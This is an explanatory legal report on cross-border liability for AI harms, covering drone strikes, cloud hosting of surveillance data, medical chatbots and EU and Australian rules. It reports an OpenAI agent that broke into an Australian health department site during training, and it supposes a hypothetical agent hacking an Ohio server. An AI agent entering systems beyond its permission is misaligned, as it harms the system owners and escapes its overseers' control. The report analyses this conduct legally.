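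The court held that Germany may have a duty to protect foreigners abroad against another state. This went further than its 2020 ruling on foreign surveillance, which concerned what Germany's own agencies do to foreigners. The duty requires both a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, in the English wording given by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025).

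The first condition requires a specific contribution of some weight by German state organs, which a court must assess in light of all the circumstances. Tolerating another state's activity can be enough, even if German organs did not decide to carry out the strike. The court observed that the relay station was built specially for these missions, that the government knew about it, and that it was necessary equipment on German soil. The court said these facts "appear suited" to establishing a special German responsibility, in a passage quoted in Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a case note for law students.

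Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, take this to mean that the nephews met the first condition, but osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge* reported that the court had left Germany's responsibility open. The court's cautious wording allows either reading, and the court did not have to settle the point because the claim failed on the second condition.

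The court said that condition required weighty evidence of likely systematic US violations of the rules protecting life, not just individual ones. The main legal question was whom a state may target in a war against an armed group. The United States targets members of such a group, whether by formal membership or by function, even when they are not fighting at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a narrower view. The court found the US position legally tenable, and said German judges must give considerable weight to their own government's view of such questions if that view is also tenable.

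Germany therefore had no concrete duty to protect the nephews. The court did not decide whether diplomatic contacts and the US assurance that activities at its bases in Germany were lawful would have been enough to fulfil such a duty.

The second condition protects governments more than it protects people. An ally can avoid a finding of systematic violation by adopting a lenient interpretation of the law that is only just defensible, and the host government can then adopt the same interpretation. This defence would be harder to use for a faulty AI system. If an army's model regularly mistakes farmers carrying tools for armed men, and its officers approve the targets without checking, the dispute is about facts, and no tenable theory of targeting permits an army to skip feasible checks. A software fault is also likely to recur across strikes, which makes systematic violations easier to show.

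### Does the duty have any force?

The first major test of the Ramstein conditions came from Gaza. A Palestinian man whose wife, daughter, father and three brothers had died in Israeli air strikes challenged German export licences for parts of tank transmissions. In February 2026 the same court refused to admit his complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2026, in German). It found that he had not adequately shown that the lower courts were wrong to deny him a concrete right to protection. It also found that the constitution did not require export law to give outsiders a right to challenge licences.

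Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026) argues that both Ramstein conditions were met, because Germany was the only country able to supply the parts and there was already extensive evidence of Israeli violations. It also criticizes the court for treating the existence of export laws as proof that they protect people. One of its two authors is a legal adviser at ECCHR, which supported the complaint, but the criticism is fair, because a right is worth little to foreigners if the rules on standing exclude them from enforcing it.

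Courts elsewhere in Europe have been reluctant too. Völkerrechtsblog's *Arms Trade Litigation before the German Federal Constitutional Court* counts 26 cases about European arms transfers, and the applicants won five of them.

### Is a data centre like the relay station?

Suppose an army runs a targeting model in a German data centre. In one respect the data centre contributes more to a strike than the relay station did, because the model proposes whom to kill, while the station passed on a human pilot's commands.

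In other respects, a data centre's connection to the German state is weaker than the station's. The United States built the station for its drones and told the German government so, but an ordinary data centre serves thousands of customers, and the officials who gave it planning permission would not have known that one of them was an army. The station was also hard to replace because of its location. An army can often move a model to another country within days, so it is harder to call any one data centre necessary.

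The comparison therefore depends on the kind of data centre. A secure facility that an ally builds for its military with the German government's consent closely resembles the relay station. Rented space on a commercial cloud does not, at least until somebody tells the government what is running there.

The 1907 Hague Convention on neutrality in land war drew a similar line for older technology. A neutral state must not let a warring state set up a wireless station on neutral soil to communicate with its forces. But it does not have to stop that state from using commercial telegraph and telephone lines, as long as it treats both sides equally. This supports a distinction between dedicated and general facilities, though the drafters had no reason to consider technology that could pick targets as well as carry messages.

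### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025 *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing an archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Common Dreams, the reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources and obtained leaked company documents. They described 11,500 terabytes of data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of calls, on servers in the Netherlands. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) adds that the system used Irish data centres.

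Microsoft carried out a review. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* reports that in September the company announced it had cut off some services to one unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The cut-off did not cover all of Microsoft's work for the Israeli military.

In December 2025 campaigners filed a complaint against Microsoft with the Irish Data Protection Commission. Most reports name the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) as the complainant, though some name the campaign group Eko. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland* quotes the ICCL's allegation that Microsoft's processing of the data "facilitated war crimes, crimes against humanity, and genocide". The ICCL also says Azure hosts critical parts of Al Minasseq, a system it calls central to Israel's control of Palestinians'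 movement. It alleges that a transfer of data out of Europe began the day after *The Guardian* published its report, and offers the regulator access to whistleblowers from Microsoft.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports that the complaint asks the regulator to investigate Microsoft's processing of Israeli military and government data and stop any that is unlawful. The regulator confirmed that it had received the complaint, which was "currently under assessment", according to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025).

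The complaint is about whether Microsoft obeyed European data protection law. Even if the regulator finds that Microsoft broke that law, this would not establish that Ireland or the Netherlands had committed an internationally wrongful act. What suppliers such as Microsoft owe the people harmed is also a separate question.

A claim against either state under Article 16 would be weak on the known facts. There is no public evidence that Irish or Dutch officials knew about the archive before August 2025, and the servers were part of a private company's business. If the data began to leave the day after the newspaper report, the governments had almost no time to act. But if Azure still hosts Al Minasseq in Europe, Ireland would find it much harder to claim later that it did not know, because an Irish state body has learned of it from the complaint.

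A human rights claim against the Netherlands might be more likely to succeed, although no court has tested one. If the recordings were stored and searched on Dutch servers, a Palestinian could cite *Wieder and Guarnieri*, the case about British surveillance, to argue that part of the interference with their privacy took place on Dutch territory, where the Netherlands must both respect people's privacy and protect it from others. The Dutch government would reply that *Wieder* concerned Britain's own spies, and that the Israeli analysts who used the recordings were in Israel.

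The case also shows that a company's servers and its lead regulator can be in different countries. According to published reports, the recordings were stored mainly in the Netherlands, but Ireland leads the supervision of Microsoft under EU data protection law because the company has its European headquarters there. A Palestinian who wants the storage to stop may therefore have to persuade Irish officials.

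### An unsuspecting host in Case B

Suppose the contractor in Case B rents servers from a commercial cloud company in a third country instead of using the ally's data centre. The data is encrypted, and that country's officials don't know that the army is using the servers.

The host state is not responsible under Article 16, because it did not know about the strike and did not help the army. The narrow version of due diligence also requires knowledge, so the state did not breach that either. Under the wide version, the affected state could argue that a careful government would have required cloud companies to check who their customers were, but even a good check might have found only a respectable software contractor.

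The position changes if the affected state sends the host a file that identifies the data centre and shows that officers are approving the model's targets within seconds. The host should then question the cloud company and the army's government, though it doesn't have to believe a party to the conflict straight away. If the evidence is detailed, the host needs more than a general assurance in reply. If the answers are poor and the strikes continue, a host that does nothing probably breaches its duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions and its duty of due diligence.

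The host state may also be responsible under Article 16, if doing nothing can count as help. Leaving the servers running probably doesn't count, if courts apply the distinction in *Bosnia v Serbia* between acting and failing to act. But if the government gave the data centre priority for scarce electricity so that the army could process more targets, it would be helping actively and with full knowledge. The contractor's ability to move the model elsewhere would not be a defence, because the help does not have to be essential.

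These rules give governments a reason to avoid finding out what their data centres do. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so that a minister who refuses to read a report on a data centre is in the same position as one who has read it. This would not help where nobody sent the government a report. The affected state may know which army fired the missile but have no way to find out where the software ran.

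### Data embassies

Some states have agreed to give up part of their authority over foreign servers. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg so that it can keep functioning after a cyberattack or an invasion. Luxembourg treats the premises much like an embassy, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. In 2025, partly to attract AI companies, Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in the country under foreign law.

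An agreement of this kind can settle whose courts may order the release of a file, but it can't remove the rights of a state that never signed it. If Estonia ran a harmful AI agent from servers in Luxembourg, the agent's conduct would be attributable to Estonia, just as it would be if the servers were in Tallinn. Luxembourg would still have its own duties to other states because the servers would be on its territory.

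The agreement does limit what Luxembourg could reasonably do. Luxembourg could not inspect the servers without permission, so a court should not blame it for failing to discover the agent. But it could protest, demand an explanation and, if necessary, end the arrangement. A host that signs away its right to inspect should also expect a court to ask why, particularly if the other state has a record of unlawful attacks.

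In some cases a data embassy could weaken the host's legal position. A government that has only allowed a commercial data centre to operate may have given no help to anyone. If it signs a treaty that sets aside secure premises for a foreign military's targeting system, it has made a specific contribution and knows what the premises are for, much as Germany did when its defence ministry approved the relay station. The host would reduce its legal risk if the agreement limited what the servers could be used for and let the host suspend it on receiving credible evidence of unlawful attacks.

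## What developers and deployers owe to people abroad

People harmed by a foreign AI system may have no claim against any state but still have one against the company that built or used the system. That claim has to rest on national law, because human rights treaties bind only the states that join them. If a patient in Case C took the health firm to the European Court of Human Rights, the Court would reject the complaint without considering what the chatbot did, because it can hear complaints only against states. In a complaint against a state, it could at most consider whether that state had failed to regulate the firm.

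One national court has come close to applying international law to a company directly. Several Eritreans sued Nevsun, a Canadian company, in Canada, alleging that they had been forced to work at a mine it mainly owned. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada held, by five votes to four, that the customary bans on slavery and forced labour might bind Nevsun. The company then settled, so no court decided whether such a claim can succeed, and a claim over careless medical advice would be very different from one over slavery.

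### What the Guiding Principles ask of companies

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set a standard for companies wherever they operate, even if local law demands less. They ask each company to carry out "human rights due diligence", which means checking whether its business harms people. (This is separate from the due diligence that states owe each other.) What the company should do about a harm depends on its connection with it:

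- A company that causes harm should stop and help to put it right. The health firm in Case C and OpenAI in Case A are both in this position.
- A company that contributes to harm should end its contribution, press the others involved to change, and help with the remedy. The model company contributed if it promoted its model for medical advice while knowing that the model made dangerous mistakes about medicines.
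- A company may be linked to harm only through a customer, as the model company would be if it had warned against medical use and the health firm had ignored the warning. It should then use its influence over the customer, but it does not have to provide a remedy.

A developer that hosts its own model has a lot of influence over customers because it can change their terms or cut them off. But the Principles are not binding, so patients cannot sue a company for ignoring them. France made part of the standard compulsory in 2017, but only for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. That threshold suits mining groups better than AI developers, which can reach hundreds of millions of people with a small staff.

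Britain may go further by putting due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends this in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

### When a parent company owes a duty

Most injured people would sue in negligence. They would have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury. The duty is often the hard part to prove when another company directly caused the harm, because the law does not ordinarily hold one company liable for what another does, even its own subsidiary.

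In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued a local copper mining company and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had polluted the water they drank and used on their crops. The UK Supreme Court held that a parent may owe a duty to its subsidiary's neighbours if it took over, supervised or advised on the relevant operations. A group-wide safety policy can create such a duty if the parent trains the subsidiary's staff to follow the policy and enforces it. A parent that publicly claims to supervise its subsidiary may owe a duty even if it does not.

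Two Nigerian communities relied on this judgment when they sued Shell over oil leaks from pipelines that its Nigerian subsidiary operated. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), the Supreme Court let their claim continue. It said control was "just a starting point", since every parent controls its subsidiaries in some sense. A court has to ask how far the parent took over or shared management of the pipelines.

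Both judgments decided only that the claimants had an arguable case, and Vedanta later settled without admitting liability. Even so, the test is much easier to meet than the test of control over conduct in the law of state responsibility. The villagers did not have to show that anyone at Vedanta had ordered a particular discharge.

### Does hosting a model count as control?

The Supreme Court applied the ordinary law of negligence, with no special rule for parent companies, so the model company in Case C could owe a duty of care even though it does not own the health firm. *Okpabi* gives four examples of how a duty can arise, and a developer could do something comparable to each.

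| How the duty arises | Example with a hosted model | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Managing the activity, alone or jointly | The developer's engineers help to design the chatbot and approve each new version | Possible if the engineers stay involved |
| Giving faulty advice or policies that the other company follows | The developer's guide to medical chatbots leaves out a necessary check | Possible, because the guide can come with the weights |
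| Enforcing its own policies | The developer reviews medical conversations and suspends careless customers | Unlikely, because the developer cannot see the conversations |
| Claiming to supervise | The developer advertises that it monitors medical uses for safety | Only if the claim covers downloaded copies |

Hosting the model, updating it and being able to switch it off probably do not create a duty by themselves. Like a parent company's shares in a subsidiary, they give the model company an opportunity to intervene. The model company does not decide which patients the health firm recruits, what instructions the chatbot follows or whether a pharmacist reviews its answers.

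In another respect, the developer is closer to the harm than Vedanta was. The staff of Vedanta's subsidiary ran the mine, but the developer's own computers produced the sentence that misled the patient. A court could therefore treat the case as being about the developer's own conduct, and ask whether it should have had patients in mind when it supplied the model. A developer that marketed the model to health companies clearly should have had them in mind.

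A developer has a weaker defence once it knows about a fault. Suppose a pharmacist tells the developer that the chatbot is approving a dangerous combination of medicines, and the developer could block those answers within an hour. If it does nothing for a month, it can hardly argue that the health firm alone was responsible for injuries to patients in that time. It could also act against one customer without shutting down its whole service, as Microsoft did when it cut off some services to an Israeli defence ministry unit.

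The enforcement example implies that by monitoring its customers, a developer may take on a duty that a less careful competitor avoids. Courts could reduce the incentive not to monitor by asking what a reasonable developer would have monitored, as well as what this one actually monitored.

Once a health firm has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can't see the chatbot's answers, correct them or switch the model off. Any duty the developer owed would mostly concern the decision to release the model and the warnings that came with it. In the nearest English case, *Begum v Maran* (2021), a worker fell to his death while breaking up an oil tanker on a beach in Bangladesh. His widow sued a British company that had helped to arrange the tanker's sale but had no control over the shipbreaking yard. The Court of Appeal allowed the claim to continue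 because the company arguably knew that the sale would send the ship to a dangerous yard.

*Begum* would be hard to extend to Case C because a developer that releases a general-purpose model knows much less about who will use it and how. *Begum* would fit better if the developer released a model specifically for medical advice after its own tests had shown the model approving dangerous combinations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a British parliamentary report, lists irreversible release and liability among ten gaps in the control of advanced AI.

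### Case C, step by step

Assume that the patients have found a court to hear their claim, and that it applies the ordinary law of negligence. They first need to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer, because different causes point to different companies:

- The model had learned something false about the medicines, and the health firm never tested for it. Both companies may be at fault.
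- The health firm connected the model to an out-of-date list of drug interactions. The fault is the firm's.
- The health firm instructed the chatbot to reassure patients and avoid sending them to a doctor. This is also the firm's fault, unless the model company recommended the wording.
- The model company updated the model without notice after the health firm had tested it, and the new version was worse. The model company is the main target, though a careful firm might have asked for notice of updates.

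The health firm's duty is easy to establish because it offered medical advice to these patients. It can't blame the chatbot as if it were a separate party. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline liable.

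Proof is harder because the evidence is split up. The patients may have screenshots of the conversation, but the health firm has the chatbot's instructions and the model company knows which version of the model was running. If both companies kept good records, an expert could put the same question to the same version a thousand times. If 300 of the answers were wrong, that would be strong evidence that testing should have found the fault. If the model company has deleted the old version, this experiment may be impossible. The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists the difficulty of identifying causes and uncertain legal liability among the problems with existing protections. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees gaps in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers.

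The patients must also prove that the advice caused their injuries. If a doctor had already told a patient to take both medicines, the patient might have taken them anyway.

Contracts between the two companies do not remove the rights of patients who never signed them. In many legal systems, if both companies are at fault for the same injury, a patient can claim the full amount from either, and that company can then claim a share from the other. The contract may change those shares. For example, the model company may have limited its liability to a year's fees, or the health firm may have promised to cover any claim arising from medical use, though that promise is worth little to the model company if the health firm is bankrupt.

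The contract is also useful evidence. If it requires the health firm to test every update, that suggests both companies saw the danger. A ban on medical use helps the model company, but much less if its sales staff knew the customer was building a medical chatbot.

The health firm might also have required patients to accept terms excluding its liability. Consumer law often makes such terms unenforceable. In Britain, for instance, a business cannot exclude liability to consumers for personal injury caused by its negligence.

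### The EU's new product liability rules

If the patients live in the European Union, they may not have to prove that the maker was negligent. A 2024 directive on defective products instead requires claimants to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers products that companies put on the EU market or into service after 9 December 2026.

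The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. The health firm counts as a manufacturer because it sells the chatbot under its own name. The model company can be liable as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, each owes the patient the full amount, and neither can exclude this liability by contract.

Under the directive, being able to supply software updates is enough to give a manufacturer control of a product, whereas in *Okpabi* the opportunity to intervene was only a starting point. A manufacturer usually has a defence if the product became defective only after it went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the software was still within its control. A hosted model will almost always be within the developer's control, but downloaded weights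 may not be. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a health firm that builds a commercial chatbot on such software can still be liable for the chatbot.

It is uncertain whether wrong advice makes a chatbot defective. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not one of its characteristics as a physical product. Under the new directive's preamble, information is not a product either. The patients can reply that a newspaper only carries advice that somebody wrote, whereas the chatbot generates its advice, so dangerous answers are a fault in how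 the software works. This seems the better view, but the Court has not ruled on it.

The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their case. Once they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, patients only have to show that a defect, or its link to their injury, is likely.

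When the manufacturer is outside the EU, injured people can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, they can claim against a fulfilment service provider, a company that stores, packs or sends out goods. This works well for a physical product such as a toaster, but a foreign health firm that sells a chatbot directly through its website may have no importer, and nobody needs to store or pack the chatbot. Injured patients would then need the firm to have an authorised representative, who may have few assets.

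The directive protects only individuals, and mainly covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people with other claims, such as those based on discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

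The withdrawal matters little to the patients in Case C, who suffered physical injuries. It matters more to people wrongly refused a loan by an AI system, and to businesses that lose money after an AI agent breaks into their computers, because they have to rely on each country's ordinary rules of fault and proof.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign companies

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems before they cause harm. It applies to companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. It can also apply to a system that runs abroad if someone uses its output in the EU. For example, a bank in Paris cannot avoid the Act by having a firm outside the EU score its loan applicants with AI.

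The health firm in Case C would have duties under the Act if it offered its chatbot to patients in the EU. A chatbot that advises on medicines would probably be a medical device and therefore "high-risk", so the firm would need risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties begin in August 2027 at the earliest. The model company already has duties, such as giving customers technical information about the model. Foreign providers of high-risk systems, and most foreign providers of general-purpose models, must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, who could also be sued under the product liability directive.

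The Act gives injured people no right to compensation, and any fines go to public authorities. But a breach can indirectly help a claimant, because a court must presume a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The Act mainly protects people in the EU, so a European company that built a medical chatbot only for patients in Africa might avoid most of its requirements.

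The Act largely excludes research, testing and development before release, but it does cover "testing in real world conditions". If the agent in Case A had entered a Spanish government site during its training, Spain would have only a weak argument that using the live internet made this a real-world test. The Act defines such a test as one that tries out a system for its intended purpose and gathers evidence of whether it meets the Act's requirements. An experimental agent can therefore harm Europeans before most of the Act's safeguards apply. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also lists controls on training and internal use among the ten gaps.

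### Did OpenAI commit a crime in Australia?

OpenAI built and used the agent in Case A, so it cannot blame a customer. Australia's federal hacking offences can cover conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so distance is not the main obstacle to a prosecution.

Prosecution is difficult because the most relevant offence, unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data, requires proof that the defendant intended to cause the access and knew that it was unauthorised. The lawyer Blaine Hattie called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026). An agent can't hold intent or knowledge, so the prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person in it had both. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, finds that hacking law also assumes human intent and suggests that the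 US Congress may need to act.

Australian courts can attribute a guilty mind to a company on broad grounds, including a company culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. If staff warned OpenAI about poor monitoring, a prosecutor could present the warnings as evidence of such a culture. But poor monitoring suggests carelessness, which is not enough for this offence. The prosecutor would also need to show that an employee, officer or agent of the company committed the physical act, and "agent" here probably means a person who represents the company, not a piece of software.

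A later case could go differently because, under Australia's criminal code, people intend a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A company that kept running an agent after learning that it almost always broke into other people's servers would find it hard to deny intending the next break-in. As far as the public evidence shows, OpenAI did not know this about its agent in June.

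A negligence claim would not require proof of intent. Australia could argue that a careful company would not have given an experimental agent open access to the internet without monitoring it. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the fix could be as simple as disconnecting the computer. The claim would be weakest on damage, because courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as the cost of an investigation.

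### What followed Australia's promise of legal consequences

Albanese said on 24 September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). He also promised there would "obviously be legal consequences". But *The Guardian* reported on 10 November that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

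The consequences so far are plans for new law. The government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident and accepted them all, but did not release the review's findings. Under several of the recommendations, the government need only consider a change. One concerns compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents by a deadline, and another concerns protecting companies that report promptly. This protection could bring problems to light sooner but might make it harder to use a company's report against it.

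The Australian government is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply if a company developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, under which a company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe and the company did not have adequate procedures to prevent it.

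The AI offence would avoid the problem of intent, but parliament would have to define "harmful conduct" itself. Bribery is already a crime, so it is clear what a company has to prevent, whereas there may be no underlying crime if an AI agent breaks into a server and no human intended it. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, the legal academic Michael Duffy welcomed the government's attention to AI harm but expected fault and foreseeability to be hard to prove. Ed Santow, of the University of Technology Sydney, thought civil penalties would be more useful, with criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety, as in workplace law. Walsh doubts that fines can deter such wealthy companies and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable.

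The rules planned for 2027 are more definite. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that advanced AI companies operating in Australia will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties.

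Covering development is important because the EU's Act largely leaves it out. But the Australian law will need to specify whether it applies to a training run in another country with a model that nobody in Australia can buy. Albanese did not directly answer when asked whether the June intrusion would have breached the planned rules. A new criminal offence could not fairly apply to that intrusion, since human rights law bars punishment for acts that were not crimes at the time.

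Parliament's committee on AI had sent the prime minister early advice on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. That condition would not cover models trained elsewhere, but an expert inside OpenAI might have noticed the June intrusion. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet improperly, and would support compulsory incident reporting.

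The committee's final report in November contained more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that they include an AI safety regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, and payment for creators whose work trains models. None is law yet, and these measures would not compensate people injured by an AI system. A separate government plan listed by the Attorney-General's Department, the "Digital Duty of Care", may come closer. It would make AI companies design their products for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. If the patients in Case C lived in Australia, it would help them only if the law let individuals sue or led the health firm to fix the chatbot in time.

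### Can a supplier of targeting systems be an accomplice?

Individuals at the contractor in Case B could also be criminally liable. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices?* (2026) considers whether suppliers of AI targeting systems could be liable for war crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Court can try only individuals. France proposed including companies during the 1998 treaty negotiations, but states could not agree. A prosecutor would therefore have to charge a director, manager or engineer of the contractor.

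Courts have convicted suppliers as accomplices in older cases. In 1946 a British military court sentenced to death the owner and a senior manager of a firm that had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. It acquitted a technician who had no influence over the supply. Dutch courts later convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it made into mustard gas.

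The Rome Statute may make prosecution harder. Under its main rule on assistance, a person who supplies the means for a crime is liable only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A contractor's director will usually say that the purpose was to make money. A second rule covers contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Under that rule, it can be enough that the director knew the group intended to commit the crime.

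In Case B, a prosecution would fail under either rule. Accomplice liability requires that someone else commit a crime, and the officer, who believed the house was a military post, did not commit the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

Now suppose the army starts bombing the homes of its opponents' families on purpose. The contractor's director learns this from the army's feedback on past strikes and has engineers adjust the system to find more such homes. The director has deliberately contributed to the plan, knowing what it was. An engineer who only maintained the servers and never saw the feedback would face much less legal risk.

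The contractor itself might still face charges in a national court. In January 2024, for example, France's highest court ruled that the cement company Lafarge must continue to face a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria. The International Criminal Court can generally try the director only if the director is a national of a state that accepts the court's jurisdiction, the crime took place on such a state's territory, or the UN Security Council refers the situation.

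## Which court can hear the claim

The patients in Case C could have a strong claim against both companies and still get nothing, because a court must settle several matters before it considers what the chatbot did. It needs jurisdiction over the defendant, and even then it may decline the case in favour of a court in another country. If it keeps the case, it must choose the applicable law and rule on any claim to immunity. Claimants who win may still have to enforce their judgment abroad to collect the money.

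A court's power over a defendant is separate from human rights jurisdiction, which is about a state's link with the victim. An English court can hear a Zambian villager's claim against an English company even if Britain owes that villager no human rights duties.

### Power over a foreign company

The safest place to sue a company is where it is based. A Californian court, for example, has jurisdiction over OpenAI wherever the harm occurred. But a foreign victim may be unable to afford a lawsuit there, and usually prefers a court nearby.

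Many countries let their courts hear a claim against a foreign company if the damage occurred on their territory. In 2002 the High Court of Australia allowed a Melbourne businessman, Joseph Gutnick, to sue the US publisher Dow Jones in Victoria over an online article. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were. The court held that the harm to Gutnick's reputation occurred where people downloaded and read the article. The patients in Case C have a simpler argument, because they read the advice, took the medicines and fell ill in the same country.

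US courts ask for more when a claimant sues a company away from its home. The claimant must generally prove that the company deliberately directed its activities at the place of the suit. A foreign health firm that advertises its chatbot in Texas has done so. The test is harder to apply to AI agents, and no court has decided whether a developer directs its activities at a place that its agent reaches on its own. Suppose a French developer's agent, looking for a statistic, breaks into a company's server in Ohio. Nobody at the developer chose Ohio or knew that the agent would go there. The developer could say that it never aimed at Ohio, and the Ohio company could reply that anyone who gives an agent access to the whole internet has chosen to act wherever the agent goes. The reply seems stronger to the extent that the rule exists to let companies predict where claimants might sue them, since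 the developer gave up that predictability by releasing an agent it could not steer.

### Suing Meta in Nairobi over a killing in Ethiopia

Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor in Ethiopia during the war over its Tigray region. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified him as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead.

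His son Abrham sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya in December 2022. The other petitioners are Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom Facebook users had also falsely accused, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Facebook's recommendation algorithm amplified hateful posts and that Meta did too little to remove them. They want Meta to change how it promotes and moderates posts, and to set up a fund of about $1.6 billion for victims. The petitioners could not find an address for Meta in Kenya, so the court let them serve the papers in California (Nothias, 2026, *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*).

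Kenya's main link with the case was a content review centre in Nairobi, where a contractor called Sama moderated Facebook posts until March 2023. Kenya was not Meta's home state, and the professor did not die there. Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no employees in Kenya, that the Kenyan constitution does not apply abroad, and that Facebook's terms of service require users to sue in the United States.

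The High Court of Kenya ruled in *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025) that it could hear the claim. The judge held that what moderators based in Kenya did or failed to do may have affected human rights in other countries, and that the court's power to decide whether someone has violated a constitutional right covered such conduct.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The judge had only to decide whether the case was so hopeless that it should end at once, and left the disputed facts for trial. The reasoning also depends much more on the human moderators than on the algorithm. If Meta had moderated Ethiopian posts with an AI system running in Virginia, the petitioners would have needed other links with Kenya, such as the advertising Meta sells there, which might have been enough. In February 2023 a Kenyan employment court kept Meta as a defendant in a former moderator's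 lawsuit partly because, Nothias reports, the company offered its products in Kenya and earned advertising revenue there.

The judge left the main AI questions to a larger bench, which the Chief Justice was to appoint. These questions include how far a platform must answer for rights violations that result from its use of AI, and whether Kenyan courts can rule on digital decisions made in Kenya that harm people elsewhere, or on those made elsewhere that harm people in Kenya.

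Meta sought permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International's *Kenya* (2025). The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026, when the court was to hear Meta's objections to new evidence the petitioners want to add. By then, the petitioners had spent almost four years on preliminary arguments. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the Kenyan government has in effect taken Meta's side because it wants outsourcing jobs. Other countries that compete for data centres and AI companies may face the same pressure.

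### When a court sends the case elsewhere

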